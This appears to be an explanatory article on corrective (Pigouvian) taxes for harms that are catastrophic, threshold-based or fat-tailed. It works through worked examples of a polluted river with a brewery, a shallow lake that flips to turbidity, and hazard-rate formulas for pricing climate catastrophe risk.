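# Pigouvian pricing under catastrophic, threshold and fat-tailed harms

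## What a corrective tax is and what it assumes about harm

A Pigouvian tax, or corrective tax, is a charge on each unit of an activity that harms other people. The rate equals the extra harm that one more unit does, so whoever decides how much of the activity to do faces its full cost. Carbon taxes and road congestion charges draw on the idea, and many economists treat it as the natural first response to pollution. Its standard cases are harms that occur in small, frequent and roughly measurable amounts. It is much less clear whether the tax can handle a harm that arrives all at once, cannot be undone, or may be too large to quantify. That question has come up for the climate, toxic chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

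### Externalities and Pigou's remedy

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and receive no payment for it. The analysis goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, who in *The Economics of Welfare* compared what an extra unit of investment yields to the investor with what it yields to society. He pointed out that investors consider only their own share. In his examples, factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables and raises the neighbours' washing and lighting bills, rabbits from one man's game preserve overrun the next man's land, and motor cars wear out the roads. Because the people harmed cannot collect compensation, the investor has reason to carry the activity too far. An activity can also benefit others, as when a lamp at a private door lights the street. Pigou proposed that the state tax harmful activities and pay bounties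 for beneficial ones. He cited the British petrol duty, which paid for roads, as an incomplete application of this idea.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm is reciprocal. In one of his cases, a London confectioner had used noisy mortars for decades before a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen. The noise prevented the doctor from listening to patients' chests, and he won an injunction. Coase argued that stopping the machinery harms the confectioner just as running it harms the doctor, so the problem is to avoid the more serious harm. If the two could bargain at no cost, they would settle on the more valuable use of the premises whichever way the court ruled. Coase granted that bargaining is often too expensive to happen. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, thought it plausible only where few people are involved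 on either side, which excludes most air and river pollution. Bargaining over catastrophes is even less plausible, since many of the people at risk are scattered over the world or not yet born.

### Deriving the tax

Let q be the amount of the activity, B(q) the total benefit to those who carry it on, and D(q) the total damage to everyone else. Society's net gain is

W(q) = B(q) − D(q).

One more unit adds B′(q) to the benefit and D′(q) to the damage. Economists call these the marginal benefit and the marginal damage. As long as the marginal benefit is the larger of the two, another unit raises W, and once the marginal damage is larger, another unit lowers it. The net gain is therefore greatest at the quantity q* where

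B′(q*) = D′(q*).

Private actors who ignore the damage continue until another unit brings them no benefit, where B′(q) = 0. If the state charges them t per unit, they maximise B(q) − tq instead and stop where B′(q) = t. Setting t = D′(q*) leads them to choose q* without a mandate.

Suppose the marginal benefit of an activity is 100 − q, where q is the number of units, and each unit does 30 of harm. Without a tax, the activity runs to 100 units, with a total benefit of 5,000, damage of 3,000 and a net gain of 2,000. With a tax of 30, it stops at 70 units, because 100 − 70 = 30. The benefit falls to 4,550, but the damage falls by more, to 2,100, so the net gain rises to 2,450. The tax removes the thirty units that benefited their producers less than they harmed everybody else, but not the other seventy, which also do harm.

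When marginal damage changes with the quantity, the right tax rate is the marginal damage at the best level of the activity, which can differ a good deal from the marginal damage today. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, imagine a factory whose output now does 50 cents of harm per unit but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed smoke control and made the other worthwhile adjustments. The correct tax is 20 cents per unit. If marginal benefit is still 100 − q and marginal damage equals q, the best quantity and the right tax are both 50. A regulator who instead set the tax at the marginal damage for the untaxed quantity of 100 units would charge 100 and shut the activity down.

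The derivation also leaves out the rest of the tax system. McKitrick (2024), in *Second-Best Optimal Emission Pricing*, restates an older result that the tax should equal marginal damage divided by the cost to the private sector of raising one more dollar of public revenue. If that cost is $1.30, the tax of 30 in the example falls to about 23, provided the government uses the proceeds to cut other taxes. This correction to the rate matters for actual carbon taxes, but the shape of the damage curve raises a more basic difficulty.

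The condition B′ = D′ identifies the best quantity only if the marginal benefit and marginal damage curves cross once, with benefit above damage before the crossing and below it afterwards. A falling marginal benefit and a steady or rising marginal damage guarantee this. If damage levels off or jumps, the curves can cross several times, and a crossing may mark a quantity that is worse than those just above and below it.

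A regulator who wants to set one fixed rate has to know roughly where the crossing lies, and so has to know the private benefits as well as the harm. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, show a way round this for a single firm. The state publishes a whole schedule of payments equal to D(q). The firm then maximises B(q) − D(q) on its own account, and the state needs to know only the harm. If the harm is uncertain, the schedule becomes the expected harm, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

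T(q) = E[D(q)].

The proof compares the state with a benevolent dictator who knows the firm's costs but knows no more than the state about the harm. The dictator would minimise control costs plus expected harm, and a firm that faces T(q) does the same. The result assumes that the harm and the firm's costs are uncorrelated. With many small firms, each would face a flat rate equal to the marginal damage of their combined total, and nobody knows that total exactly until the period is over.

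So uncertainty about harm is not in itself a reason to give up the tax or replace it with a limit. But this argument assumes that an expected harm exists and that someone can calculate it. Baumol and Oates doubted that anyone could do so even for ordinary pollution. They wrote that the basic trouble with Pigou's cure is that "we do not know how to determine the dosages that it calls for."

### Taxes, caps and bans

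A tax fixes the price of an activity and lets the people who pay it choose the quantity. A cap is a legal limit on the total quantity, and a ban is a cap of zero. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a cap amounts to a peculiar tax schedule that charges nothing up to the limit and a prohibitive amount above it.

With full information, a cap of 70 units has the same result in the example as a tax of 30. The results can differ when the regulator is wrong about something, for instance if the activity turns out to be more valuable than expected, with a marginal benefit of 120 − q. The best quantity is then 90. Producers would move to 90 under the tax without any change to its rate, but the cap would hold them at 70 and forgo a net gain of 200. A ban would forgo the entire net gain. By the marginal rule, a ban is right only when even the first unit does more harm than good, which in the original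 example would take a harm of at least 100 per unit.

A uniform tax also shifts pollution cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply. If factory A can cut its smoke for a tenth of what it would cost factory B, ordering both to cut by half wastes money. Baumol and Oates explain that under a uniform tax, each factory cuts until its next reduction would cost as much as the tax, so A does most of the cutting. They cite one calculation for water quality in which uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls. A cap can achieve much of the same saving if the government divides it into permits that firms can trade.

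The best-known marginal damage in use is the social cost of carbon, the present value of all the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To calculate present value, analysts convert future harms into today's money, giving less weight to more distant ones. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2023), the harms that belong in the figure include lost farm output, damage to health, flooding, disruption of energy systems, migration and the risk of conflict. In practice every estimate is partial because data and models do not cover everything, as EPA's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon and Other Greenhouse Gases* (2024) acknowledges. Estimates also vary very widely. Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* (2026) contains 14,884 of them, with a long tail of high values.

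The social cost of carbon equals a Pigouvian tax only when analysts calculate it along the best path of emissions, for the same reason that the factory should pay 20 cents and not 50. Governments also use the figure without taxing anyone. In December 2023, EPA introduced its new estimates to value the climate benefits of a regulation on the oil and gas industry (EPA, *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2023).

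### What the rule takes for granted

A corrective tax relies on six assumptions. For smoke, traffic and household waste, they hold well enough or fail in ways that matter little, but a single catastrophe can violate several of them at once.

**Harms add up across sources.** A town that charges households for each bag of rubbish assumes that one family's bag costs the same to remove whatever the neighbours throw out. Pigou made an exception where people's actions interlock, and wanted town authorities to limit the height and density of buildings directly. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston argued that when two firms harm each other, taxes are likely to work only if the harm leaves each firm's marginal cost unchanged. *Separability and vanishing externalities* finds even that too optimistic. The assumption fails for catastrophes that need a combination of causes, such as several stresses on one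 ecosystem, or a race in which each competitor's haste makes the others less careful.

A corrective tax assumes that marginal damage rises smoothly. On a busy road, each additional car delays the others a little more than the last one did, and a slightly wrong toll produces a slightly wrong amount of traffic. Oates and Baumol contrast this with a river that absorbs waste up to a point, after which its dissolved oxygen can fall to zero. The assumption fails when a system has a tipping point, a level of stress beyond which it moves to a different state.

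**A corrective tax assumes that expected damage is finite and that someone can estimate it.** A motor insurer cannot tell which customers will crash next year, but it can predict the total bill fairly closely from its records of many past crashes. Unprecedented harms have no such record. Harms are fat-tailed when larger outcomes become rarer so slowly that the extremes can dominate the average, and such harms may have no finite average to estimate.

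**Each actor's contribution can be measured.** A water company can charge by the litre because every house has a meter. Even in ordinary cases metering may cost more than it is worth, which is why, according to Oates and Baumol, small American communities did not charge for additional local telephone calls. The assumption fails when an activity adds only a small probability of disaster. No meter records that a laboratory has raised the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in a hundred thousand, and if the pandemic comes, its source may be impossible to trace.

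**A corrective tax assumes that the payer responds to the charge and can pay it.** A commuter who faces a toll, for example, can take the bus or pay out of wages. Oates and Baumol warned that polluters' responses are hard to predict, and that a few dominant firms may pass a tax on to their customers. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and that an electric utility worth a hundred million dollars may therefore build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. Shavell is discussing payment after an accident. A tax on the risk itself, due beforehand, avoids part of this problem, but only if someone can measure the risk. The assumption fails when a harm is larger than the wealth of anyone who could cause it.

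**A corrective tax assumes that mistakes can be corrected later.** Singapore reviews its road charges every quarter, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Reviewing Implementation of Increase in ERP Rates Amid Rising Petrol and Fuel Costs* (2026). When traffic at four locations stayed too slow, the authorities raised the charges there, at one of them from S$3 to S$4 for a half-hour of the morning peak, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026* (2026). Drivers had lost some time in queues during the three months when the charge was too low. If the harm is irreversible, raising the tax later cannot repair it. Pollutants that accumulate come close to this, because a lower rate of emission only slows the build-up. Oates and Baumol, otherwise firm advocates of taxes, saw a strong case for banning such pollutants outright and gave the American ban on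 the pesticide DDT as an example.

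## When damage levels off or jumps: several optima and misleading taxes

Severe enough pollution can make the marginal benefit and marginal damage curves cross more than once. Once a polluted river has put a fishery out of business, more pollution does the fishery no further harm, so marginal damage falls to zero when total damage is at its greatest. Economists call this a nonconvexity, a shape of costs or damages that allows several local optima. A local optimum is a quantity that is better than those just above and below it but not necessarily the best overall.

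### A victim who has closed down

Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe*, describes an abattoir that pollutes a river and a brewery downstream that needs the water. Some invented numbers show what this can do to a tax. Let q again be the amount of the harmful activity, here the abattoir's output, and let its benefit be

B(q) = 20q − 0.5q².

The damage to the brewery is 2q² until it reaches 180, the brewery's entire profit. At that point, when q is about 9.5, the brewery closes, and the damage stays at 180 however much the abattoir expands.

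The marginal benefit is 20 − q. While the brewery is open, the marginal damage is 4q, and the two are equal at 16 when q = 4. After the brewery closes, the marginal damage is zero, and the marginal benefit falls to zero at q = 20. Both outputs satisfy the marginal rule, but one is worth twice as much as the other.

| Output | Tax that leads to it | Benefit | Damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
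| 4 | 16 | 72 | 32 | 40 |
| 9.5 | 10.5 | 145 | 180 | −35 |
| 20 | 0 | 200 | 180 | 20 |

A regulator who arrives after the brewery has closed measures zero marginal damage, sets no tax and stays at the worse point. A small trial tax does not help. A tax of 5 cuts output to 15 and costs the abattoir 12.5 in lost benefit, but the brewery remains closed and the damage is still 180. If the regulator keeps adjusting the tax in small steps towards the measured marginal damage, any starting tax below about 10.5 ends at zero, and any higher one ends at 16.

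The better optimum need not be the cleaner one. If the brewery's profit had been only 100, it would have closed at an output of about 7, and the untaxed river would yield a net benefit of 100, against 40 with the tax. The marginal benefit and marginal damage at outputs of 4 and 20 would be the same as before, so measuring them at either point cannot show which optimum is better. As Mallory explains, that depends on whether the full cost of controlling the pollution exceeds the brewery's full profit.

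The tax still works in this example, since a charge of 16 leads the abattoir to the best output. The mistake is using the current marginal damage to set the rate. A single polluter facing a payment schedule equal to the total damage would compare 40 with 20 and choose correctly. For a thousand small polluters, the schedule reduces to a flat rate, which is zero at a total output of 20.

### Production sets and markets for pollution rights

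In 1972 William Baumol and David Bradford traced the nonconvexity behind such cases to the combinations of goods that an economy can produce. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, traced it to markets in which victims sell the right to pollute. The two arguments have different consequences for a tax, though later writers have sometimes treated them as one.

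A set of feasible outcomes is convex if every mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. If a town can have either 100 units of electricity or 100 loads of clean laundry, convexity requires that it can also have 50 of each. Baumol and Bradford argued that a strong enough externality makes such mixtures impossible, even when neither industry is unusual on its own.

Suppose the town has 100 workers, and each can generate one unit of electricity. A load of laundry takes one worker in clean air, but the smoke from each unit of electricity adds a hundredth of a worker to every load. When 50 workers generate electricity, the other 50 can wash only 33 loads. If both products sell for $1, the town earns $100 by specialising in either and less by producing both. The marginal rule holds at the worst combination, about 41 of each, which earns $83. If the state taxes electricity at the marginal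 damage there, about 29 cents a unit, both industries just break even, so no producer has a reason to change anything.

In *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a textbook chapter first published in 1988, Baumol and Oates (2012) point out that even a slight harmful externality creates a nonconvexity in an economy with constant returns everywhere. The town is an example, because doubling the workers in either industry doubles its output as long as the smoke stays the same. Where returns diminish, only a strong externality creates a nonconvexity. They add that taxes can move an economy within its set of possibilities but cannot change the shape of the set, which depends on technology.

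Starrett's argument concerns a remedy that economists associate with Kenneth Arrow, in which every external effect becomes a commodity with its own price. The victim's side of such a market is convex only if profit, once it starts to fall as pollution rises, keeps falling at least as fast forever. A firm's profit cannot do this, because the firm can close and lose nothing more. The nonconvexity is therefore present whenever pollution harms a firm, even slightly.

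As a result, the market may have no equilibrium price. Suppose the brewery owns the river and sells the abattoir rights to pollute it at 16 each. If the brewery sells 4 rights and stays open, it earns 64 from the rights and 148 from beer, for a total of 212. If it closes, it could sell 20 rights and earn 320, or sell a thousand and earn 16,000, but the abattoir wants only 4 at that price. At any positive price, the brewery would like to sell an unlimited number of rights. At a price of zero, it offers none, while the abattoir wants 20. Mallory notes that giving the rights to the polluters causes a similar problem, because new firms can enter the market just to collect payments for not polluting.

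Limiting the number of rights can restore an equilibrium, but in this example the limit has to be tight. If the brewery may sell at most 13 rights, closing down would bring in 208, so it prefers to sell 4 and stay in business. With a limit of 14, it would rather close. In *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution*, Crone (1983) concluded that in permit markets where victims can trade, the equilibrium likewise depends on how many permits the government issues and may not be at the best level of pollution.

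A tax of 16 can still work, because the brewery does not have to offer anything for sale. Starrett's result is a reason to distrust markets in which victims trade pollution rights. The difficulty with a tax is that several rates can each satisfy the marginal rule.

### Damage that arrives in steps

A river usually has more than one use, and Mallory points out that each use ends at its own level of contamination. People might stop drinking the water first, and later a cannery might be unable to use it or the authorities might ban fishing. Marginal damage peaks near each of these levels and drops once the use has ended, which can produce a local optimum just below each peak. In the extreme case, there would be one nonconvexity for each combination of use and contaminant.

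Mallory's example is a site at Ville Mercier, near Montreal, where lagoons for toxic liquid waste opened in the 1960s on sandy farmland and drained almost as fast as they filled. An incinerator replaced them in 1972, but the liquids had already soaked into the ground. In 1982 the Quebec environment ministry banned many farms in six municipalities, and a very large cannery, from using the groundwater. They had to find other supplies, probably at a much higher cost. The case shows that a harm can arrive all at once when contamination crosses a threshold. Mallory did not estimate the benefits and damages on either side of that threshold, so the case is not evidence that a regulator relying on marginal damage would have chosen wrongly.

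When damage rises in a sharp step, the best output may lie right at the edge. Suppose the abattoir's benefit is as before, but it does no damage up to an output of 12 and a fixed damage of 100 beyond that. The best output is then 12, with a net benefit of 168, compared with 100 at an output of 20. A tax of 8 achieves this because it equals the abattoir's marginal benefit at 12, even though marginal damage is zero on either side of the step. The right tax depends on where the step is and how much the polluter gains from the last permitted unit. The size of the damage hardly matters, since any step larger than 32 would give the same answer.

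### A lake that flips

The brewery could perhaps reopen if the water improved, but some natural systems recover much less readily. Economists have studied shallow lakes more closely than any other example. Fertiliser washes phosphorus off fields into the lake, where it feeds algae. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, describes how the algae cloud the water until the plants on the bottom die for lack of light. Without the plants, the tiny animals that eat algae lose their shelter and fall prey to fish, and the sediment comes loose and clouds the water further. Using a little less fertiliser does not bring the plants back, because the water stays too dark for them to grow.

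This is a regime shift, a move to a different state that may be slow, costly or impossible to undo. The lake also shows hysteresis, which means that it returns to its old state only if the stress falls well below the level that tipped it. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use this equation for the phosphorus:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(x² + 1).

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the lake's algae, and a is the loading, the inflow from farms and sewage. The parameter b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus to sediment, outflow and other living things. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake feeds back into its water. It is small in a clear lake, rises steeply as x increases, and levels off at 1. The units are rescaled, so only comparisons between numbers matter.

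In equilibrium, the lake's phosphorus loading a and phosphorus level x satisfy a = bx − x²/(x² + 1). Mäler and colleagues set b at 0.6. As the loading slowly increases from zero, the phosphorus level at first rises only gently. It reaches about 0.41 at a loading of 0.1021. Above that loading the lake has no clear equilibrium, so the phosphorus level climbs to about 1.02. Reducing the loading to 0.10 then leaves the lake turbid, and the lake clears only when the loading falls to 0.0898.

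Lakes with other values of b behave differently. If b is above about 0.65 (exactly 3√3/8), phosphorus responds smoothly to the loading and the lake never flips. If b is 0.5 or less, a lake that has flipped stays turbid even when the inflow stops altogether, and only a change in b, for example through the release of certain fish, can restore it. In *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, Gromov and Upmann (2021) call lakes with high, intermediate and low b reversible, hysteretic and irreversible, respectively. It can be hard to tell which type a real lake is because, as Mäler and colleagues acknowledge, parameter estimates vary considerably from lake to lake.

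Mäler and colleagues do not assume that the lake ought to be clear. Farming benefits from the loading and everybody else suffers from the phosphorus, so they measure welfare as

ln a − cx²,

where c is the weight that society puts on clean water. If c is 0.36 or less, the best policy is to let the lake become turbid and farm intensively. They set c at 1, for which the best loading is 0.10 and the phosphorus settles at 0.33. The flip point is only 2 per cent above that loading. A lake that had already flipped would, at the same loading of 0.10, have a phosphorus level of 1, so farmers would gain exactly as much while the damage would be about nine times as great.

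Wagener thinks optimisation typically pushes a system this close to its limit, and warns that a small model error or random shock could then take the lake past its flip point. These calculations assume that the planner knows exactly where that point is, but few real regulators do.

The marginal rule can mislead a regulator even more here than on the river. In a clear lake, marginal damage rises without limit as the loading approaches the flip point, but in a turbid lake it falls as the loading increases. With b at 0.52 and c at 1.3, Wagener finds two local optima, a clear lake with a loading of about 0.072 and a turbid one with a loading of about 0.047. The clear lake is better for everybody because it allows more farming and has cleaner water. But a regulator who starts with a turbid lake and reduces the loading until marginal benefit equals marginal damage will stop at 0.047. To reach the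 better outcome, the regulator would have to cut the loading to about 0.02, wait for the lake to clear, and then let farmers raise it to 0.072.

### Taxing the users of the lake

Several towns or countries often share a lake, and each bears only part of the damage its phosphorus does. Mäler and colleagues therefore let n communities choose their own loadings. With two communities and no tax, there are two equilibria. In one, the total loading is 0.1012 and the lake barely stays clear. In the other, the total loading is 0.2108, the phosphorus is at 1.51, and each community is worse off by about as much as if it had been forced to cut its own loading by three quarters.

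The ideal tax would change continuously with the state of the lake, which Mäler and colleagues regard as impractical. They examine a constant tax instead, set so that the best steady state becomes an equilibrium. If a* is the total loading in that state, the tax per unit is

τ = (n − 1)/a*.

The formula follows from how the communities share the damage. At the optimum, a unit of phosphorus does n/a* of harm across all the communities. The community that releases it already accounts for its own 1/n share, so the tax covers the rest.

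With two communities, the constant tax returns even a badly polluted lake to the clear optimum. With ten, there is still only one stable outcome. With a hundred, there are two: a clear lake with phosphorus at 0.35 and a turbid one with phosphorus at 1.0. If the lake held too much phosphorus when the tax began, it stays turbid.

The tax fails in the turbid lake even though it achieves the intended loading, which is close to 0.10 in both outcomes. With a hundred users, each bears so little of the damage that the tax alone determines how much phosphorus it releases. The tax therefore holds total loading near 0.10, and at that level the lake stays in whichever state it started, clear or turbid. With two users, each bears half of the damage. Further phosphorus does a great deal of harm in a turbid lake just above the return point, so self-interest leads them to cut back further than the tax alone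 would lead them to, and loading falls far enough for the lake to clear.

A tax that varies with the condition of the lake can do better. *Solving Ecological Management Problems Using Dynamic Programming* (Grüne, Kato and Semmler, 2002) studied a similar lake under a single decision-maker and found that a tax rate that rises with the stock of phosphorus can lead to the clear state from any starting point. But by the paper's own welfare measure, some of the lakes this tax clears would be better left turbid. The tax therefore enforces a prior choice of the clear state, which the paper justifies by pointing to harms the measure omits, such as the loss of species, and to future generations who may care more about clean water.

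Impatience can also make the lake's starting state matter. In the model of Mäler and colleagues, a single planner with a discount rate of 0.03 would restore the lake from any starting point. At rates above roughly 0.1, whether the lake ends up clear or turbid can depend on its initial state, even under the best possible management, because restoring it requires sacrifice now for clean water later.

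### Disputes over the cause and the frequency

Some economists deny that externalities have any special connection with nonconvexity. Papandreou (2000), in *Externality, Convexity and Institutions*, argues that an externality is only a missing market or property right. On this view, Starrett's problem comes from the particular way Arrow's markets work, and Baumol and Bradford's comes from a definition of "strong" harm that would make even ordinary production nonconvex. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental Nonconvexities in Arrovian Markets and a Coasian Solution to the Problem*, also blame the structure of the markets. Conley (2004) proves that an economy with differently designed markets, which trade externalities directly, has a competitive equilibrium.

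The brewery's offer to sell a thousand pollution rights gives this objection some support. The offer is absurd because the abattoir could never use them, and a sensible market would not let anyone sell unlimited rights.

Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, accepts part of the argument by distinguishing two kinds of shared harm. Nonconvexity arises from harms that firms produce, such as pollution, but not from the kind that Boyd and Conley analyse, which nobody produces. Murty concludes that an equilibrium with Pigouvian taxes may be inefficient, and that a procedure devised by Duncan Foley, which uses quantities as well as prices, can restore efficiency. Roughly, an outcome is an equilibrium under Foley's procedure only if nobody can propose a different level of the shared good or harm, and a way to pay for it, that everyone would prefer.

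The objection is convincing as a criticism of Starrett's markets, but it does not remove the two optima on the river, where nobody trades pollution rights. Redesigning a market would not change the brewery's costs or its ability to close, which produce the net benefits of 40 and 20 and the loss of 35 in between. It also would not change the algae and sediment that produce a similar pattern in the lake.

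An institution can change whether people compare whole outcomes or only small steps. Chavas shows in *Coase Revisited* that the Coase theorem on bargaining still holds under nonconvexity. On the river, the abattoir would lose 128 by cutting its output from 20 to 4, and the brewery would gain 148 by reopening, so the two could agree on a price for the entire change. They would never reach that outcome by bargaining one unit at a time, because the closed brewery would pay nothing for the first unit of reduction.

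It is much less clear how often any of this matters in practice. Mallory knew of no empirical studies in 1988, and noted that other economists had pointed out the same gap fourteen years earlier. Paul Burrows, whose survey Mallory quotes, doubted that external costs generally produce nonconvexities that matter. He added that a local optimum may still be a large improvement on having no policy. That is true of the turbid lake, where reducing the loading to 0.047 is better than leaving the farmers alone, but not of the river, where the local optimum at an output of 20 is what happens without a policy. Mallory reached the opposite conclusion from Burrows, but based it on the single case from Quebec.

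### Choosing between the optima

A regulator who suspects a nonconvexity has to compare the total benefit and the total damage at each local optimum. Mallory credits this suggestion to Starrett and Zeckhauser's *Treating External Diseconomies* (1974), among others, and proposes using a cost-benefit analysis to identify the right region, then the usual small adjustments to the tax to find the exact optimum within it. The analyst does not have to examine every quantity. For a river, the contamination levels at which particular uses end provide a short list of candidates.

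Comparing the two optima requires more information than applying the marginal rule, and some of it concerns conditions that nobody can currently observe. When the brewery has been closed for years, the regulator must estimate what it would earn if it were open. In the example, an estimate of 158 instead of 180, which is 12 per cent too low, would reverse the ranking of the two optima. Lost fishing or swimming has no market price, so analysts have to infer its value from travel spending, house prices or surveys. Where such figures are too unreliable, Mallory falls back on the method that Baumol and Oates proposed in 1971, in which the government sets a standard for water quality and uses a tax to meet it as cheaply as possible. Mallory suggests setting the standard close to one of the levels at which a use ends.

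Once the regulator has chosen an output of 4, either a tax of 16 or a cap of 4 will achieve it, at least when the benefits are known. But the regulator has to set the full tax or cap from the start. Cutting output from 20 to 9.5 costs the abattoir 55 and doesn't reduce the damage. Cutting it further, from 9.5 to 4, costs another 73 and provides the entire saving of 148. A cautious trial with a low tax would impose costs without any visible benefit, and officials might abandon the policy before output fell far enough to reduce the damage.

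A turbid lake with many users needs two tax rates in turn. In the model of Mäler and colleagues, a tax about an eighth above the long-run rate would push the loading below the return point, and the regulator would have to keep it there until the water cleared. The regulator could then lower the tax to the long-run rate, which keeps a clear lake clear. This works only for lakes with b above 0.5. In an irreversible lake, the tax has to be high enough before the flip, because no later rate will clear the water.

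## How to price an activity that raises the chance of a catastrophe

When a regulator knows exactly where damage jumps, marginal damage is of little use for setting a price, because it is zero for every unit except the one that crosses the threshold, which causes the whole jump. Uncertainty about the threshold can restore a meaningful price, because each unit adds a small probability of crossing it and therefore a small expected damage.

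The abattoir in the earlier example gets a benefit of 20q − 0.5q² from producing q units, and causes a fixed damage of 100 once output passes a certain level. Suppose the regulator knows only that this level is between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. Each unit of output then has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering the damage, so it adds 5 to the expected damage. With a tax of 5 per unit, the abattoir produces 15 units and the expected net benefit is 112.5, compared with 100 if it pays no tax.

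This works well only when the uncertainty is wide. If the regulator knows that the jump lies between 11 and 13, each unit in that range adds 50 to expected damage, while units below 11 add nothing. The best output is then 11, so the regulator again has to find the point where expected damage starts to rise.

### The hazard rate

The abattoir makes a single choice, but a pollutant that accumulates can create a risk that continues year after year. Economists describe such a risk with a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 2.5 per cent, the average wait is 1/0.025, or 40 years. The probability of no catastrophe in the first 40 years is e⁻¹, about 37 per cent.

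Let P be the stock of the pollutant and H(P) the hazard rate at that stock. The marginal hazard, H′(P), is the increase in the hazard rate caused by one more unit. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw (2018) assume in *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend off Climate Catastrophes* that the hazard rate is 2.5 per cent per year with 826 billion tonnes of carbon in the atmosphere and 6.7 per cent with twice as much. The average wait for a catastrophe would fall from 40 years to 15. If the hazard rate rises linearly between these levels, each additional billion tonnes of carbon adds about 0.00005 to it, or one chance in 20,000 per year. If the doubling took 50 years, the probability of a catastrophe during that time would be 91 per cent.

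### The three parts of the tax

To find the right tax, follow one extra tonne of carbon dioxide through the years before the catastrophe. In each of those years, it does harm in three ways:

- It does ordinary damage, for example to crops. Call this D′.
- It raises the hazard rate by H′. If the catastrophe would cost L, this adds H′L to the expected loss. L is the value of the future without the catastrophe minus its value afterwards.
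- It may still be in the air when the catastrophe happens. The probability that this is the year is H. If a tonne does harm worth τᴬ from that moment on, this adds Hτᴬ.

These amounts count for less the later they come. People discount the future at an interest rate r, and a fraction γ of the extra tonne leaves the atmosphere each year. The catastrophe may also have happened already, which ends all three flows, and the probability that it has not happened falls at the rate H. The discount rate therefore has to include the hazard rate itself. If all the quantities stay constant, the tax is

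τ = (D′ + H′L + Hτᴬ) / (r + γ + H).

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw derive a more general version, in which everything can change over time. They call the part from H′L "risk-averting" and the part from Hτᴬ "raising the stakes".

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $500 trillion, and each additional billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the air raises the yearly hazard rate by 0.00001. A billion tonnes then adds $5 billion a year to the expected loss, or $5 a year for each tonne. If the interest rate is 2 per cent, the decay rate 0.5 per cent and the hazard rate 2.5 per cent, the combined discount rate is 5 per cent and the present value of $5 a year is $100. The tax therefore needs to include $100 a tonne for the increased chance of catastrophe.

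Suppose a tonne also does $1 of ordinary damage a year, before and after the catastrophe. After the catastrophe, the discount rate no longer includes the hazard rate, so the present value of the remaining harm from a tonne is $1/0.025, or $40.

| Harm from one more tonne | Amount per year | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | $1 | $20 |
| Marginal hazard × loss | $5 | $100 |
| Hazard rate × harm after the catastrophe | $1 | $20 |
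| Total | $7 | $140 |

Without a risk of catastrophe, ordinary damage would justify a tax of $40. With the risk, that $40 consists of $20 for harm before the catastrophe and $20 for harm after it, and the marginal hazard adds $100, which brings the tax to $140. An analyst who added the hazard rate to the discount rate but left out the harm after the catastrophe would set the tax $20 too low. That harm matters more if the catastrophe makes the climate more sensitive to emissions. If each tonne did twice as much harm afterwards, this part of the tax would be $40 and the total $160.

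Regulators can charge this tax without tracing a catastrophe to any particular factory. They only have to count tonnes of carbon dioxide, because every tonne adds equally to the stock.

### What happens to the tax after the catastrophe

In the example, the tax drops from $140 to $40 on the day the catastrophe happens. If the activity did no ordinary damage, the tax would drop to zero, because there would be no catastrophe left to prevent. This does not mean that the tax was a mistake, since it could only reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

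The result depends on the catastrophe happening only once. Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, also considers a climate in which one disaster does not change the chance of another, and in that case the catastrophe part of the tax continues. The total tax can rise after the event if each tonne then does much more harm.

It may be right to emit less before a catastrophe than after it, even when the catastrophe makes pollution more harmful. De Zeeuw and Zemel, in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, study a shift that permanently increases the damage from pollution. If the hazard rate depends strongly on the stock of pollution, the best level of emissions is lower before the shift, because cutting emissions before the shift reduces the chance that it happens as well as the ordinary damage.

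### A lasting risk or a hidden threshold

So far the hazard rate has depended on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, no matter how long it has been there. Clarke and Reed used a hazard of this type in 1994. It suits a system that faces random shocks and becomes less able to withstand them as the stress increases. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, give the example of a coral reef. Heavy fishing removes grazing fish, so algae are more likely to take over the reef after a bleaching event. Even if the fishing gets no heavier, the reef remains at risk every year. With a constant hazard rate above zero, the shift will eventually happen, and the catastrophe part of the tax is due until it does.

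The other possibility is that the threshold is a fixed number that nobody knows. In that case, only new highs carry any risk. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, adopt this approach, and credit Tsur and Zemel (1996) with the idea that a planner learns from ground already crossed safely. They assume that the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest so far, T, and an upper limit, which they set at 4.27°C of warming. If the temperature rises to T₁, the probability of crossing the threshold is

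(T₁ − T) / (4.27 − T).

The probability of a catastrophe is zero if the temperature stays the same or falls. Warming so far is 0.73°C, and the next tenth of a degree carries a 2.8 per cent risk. If warming reaches 3.27°C without a catastrophe, the risk from the next tenth is 10 per cent. The risk rises because each safe step rules out the range just crossed, which makes the threshold more likely to lie in each part of the range that remains.

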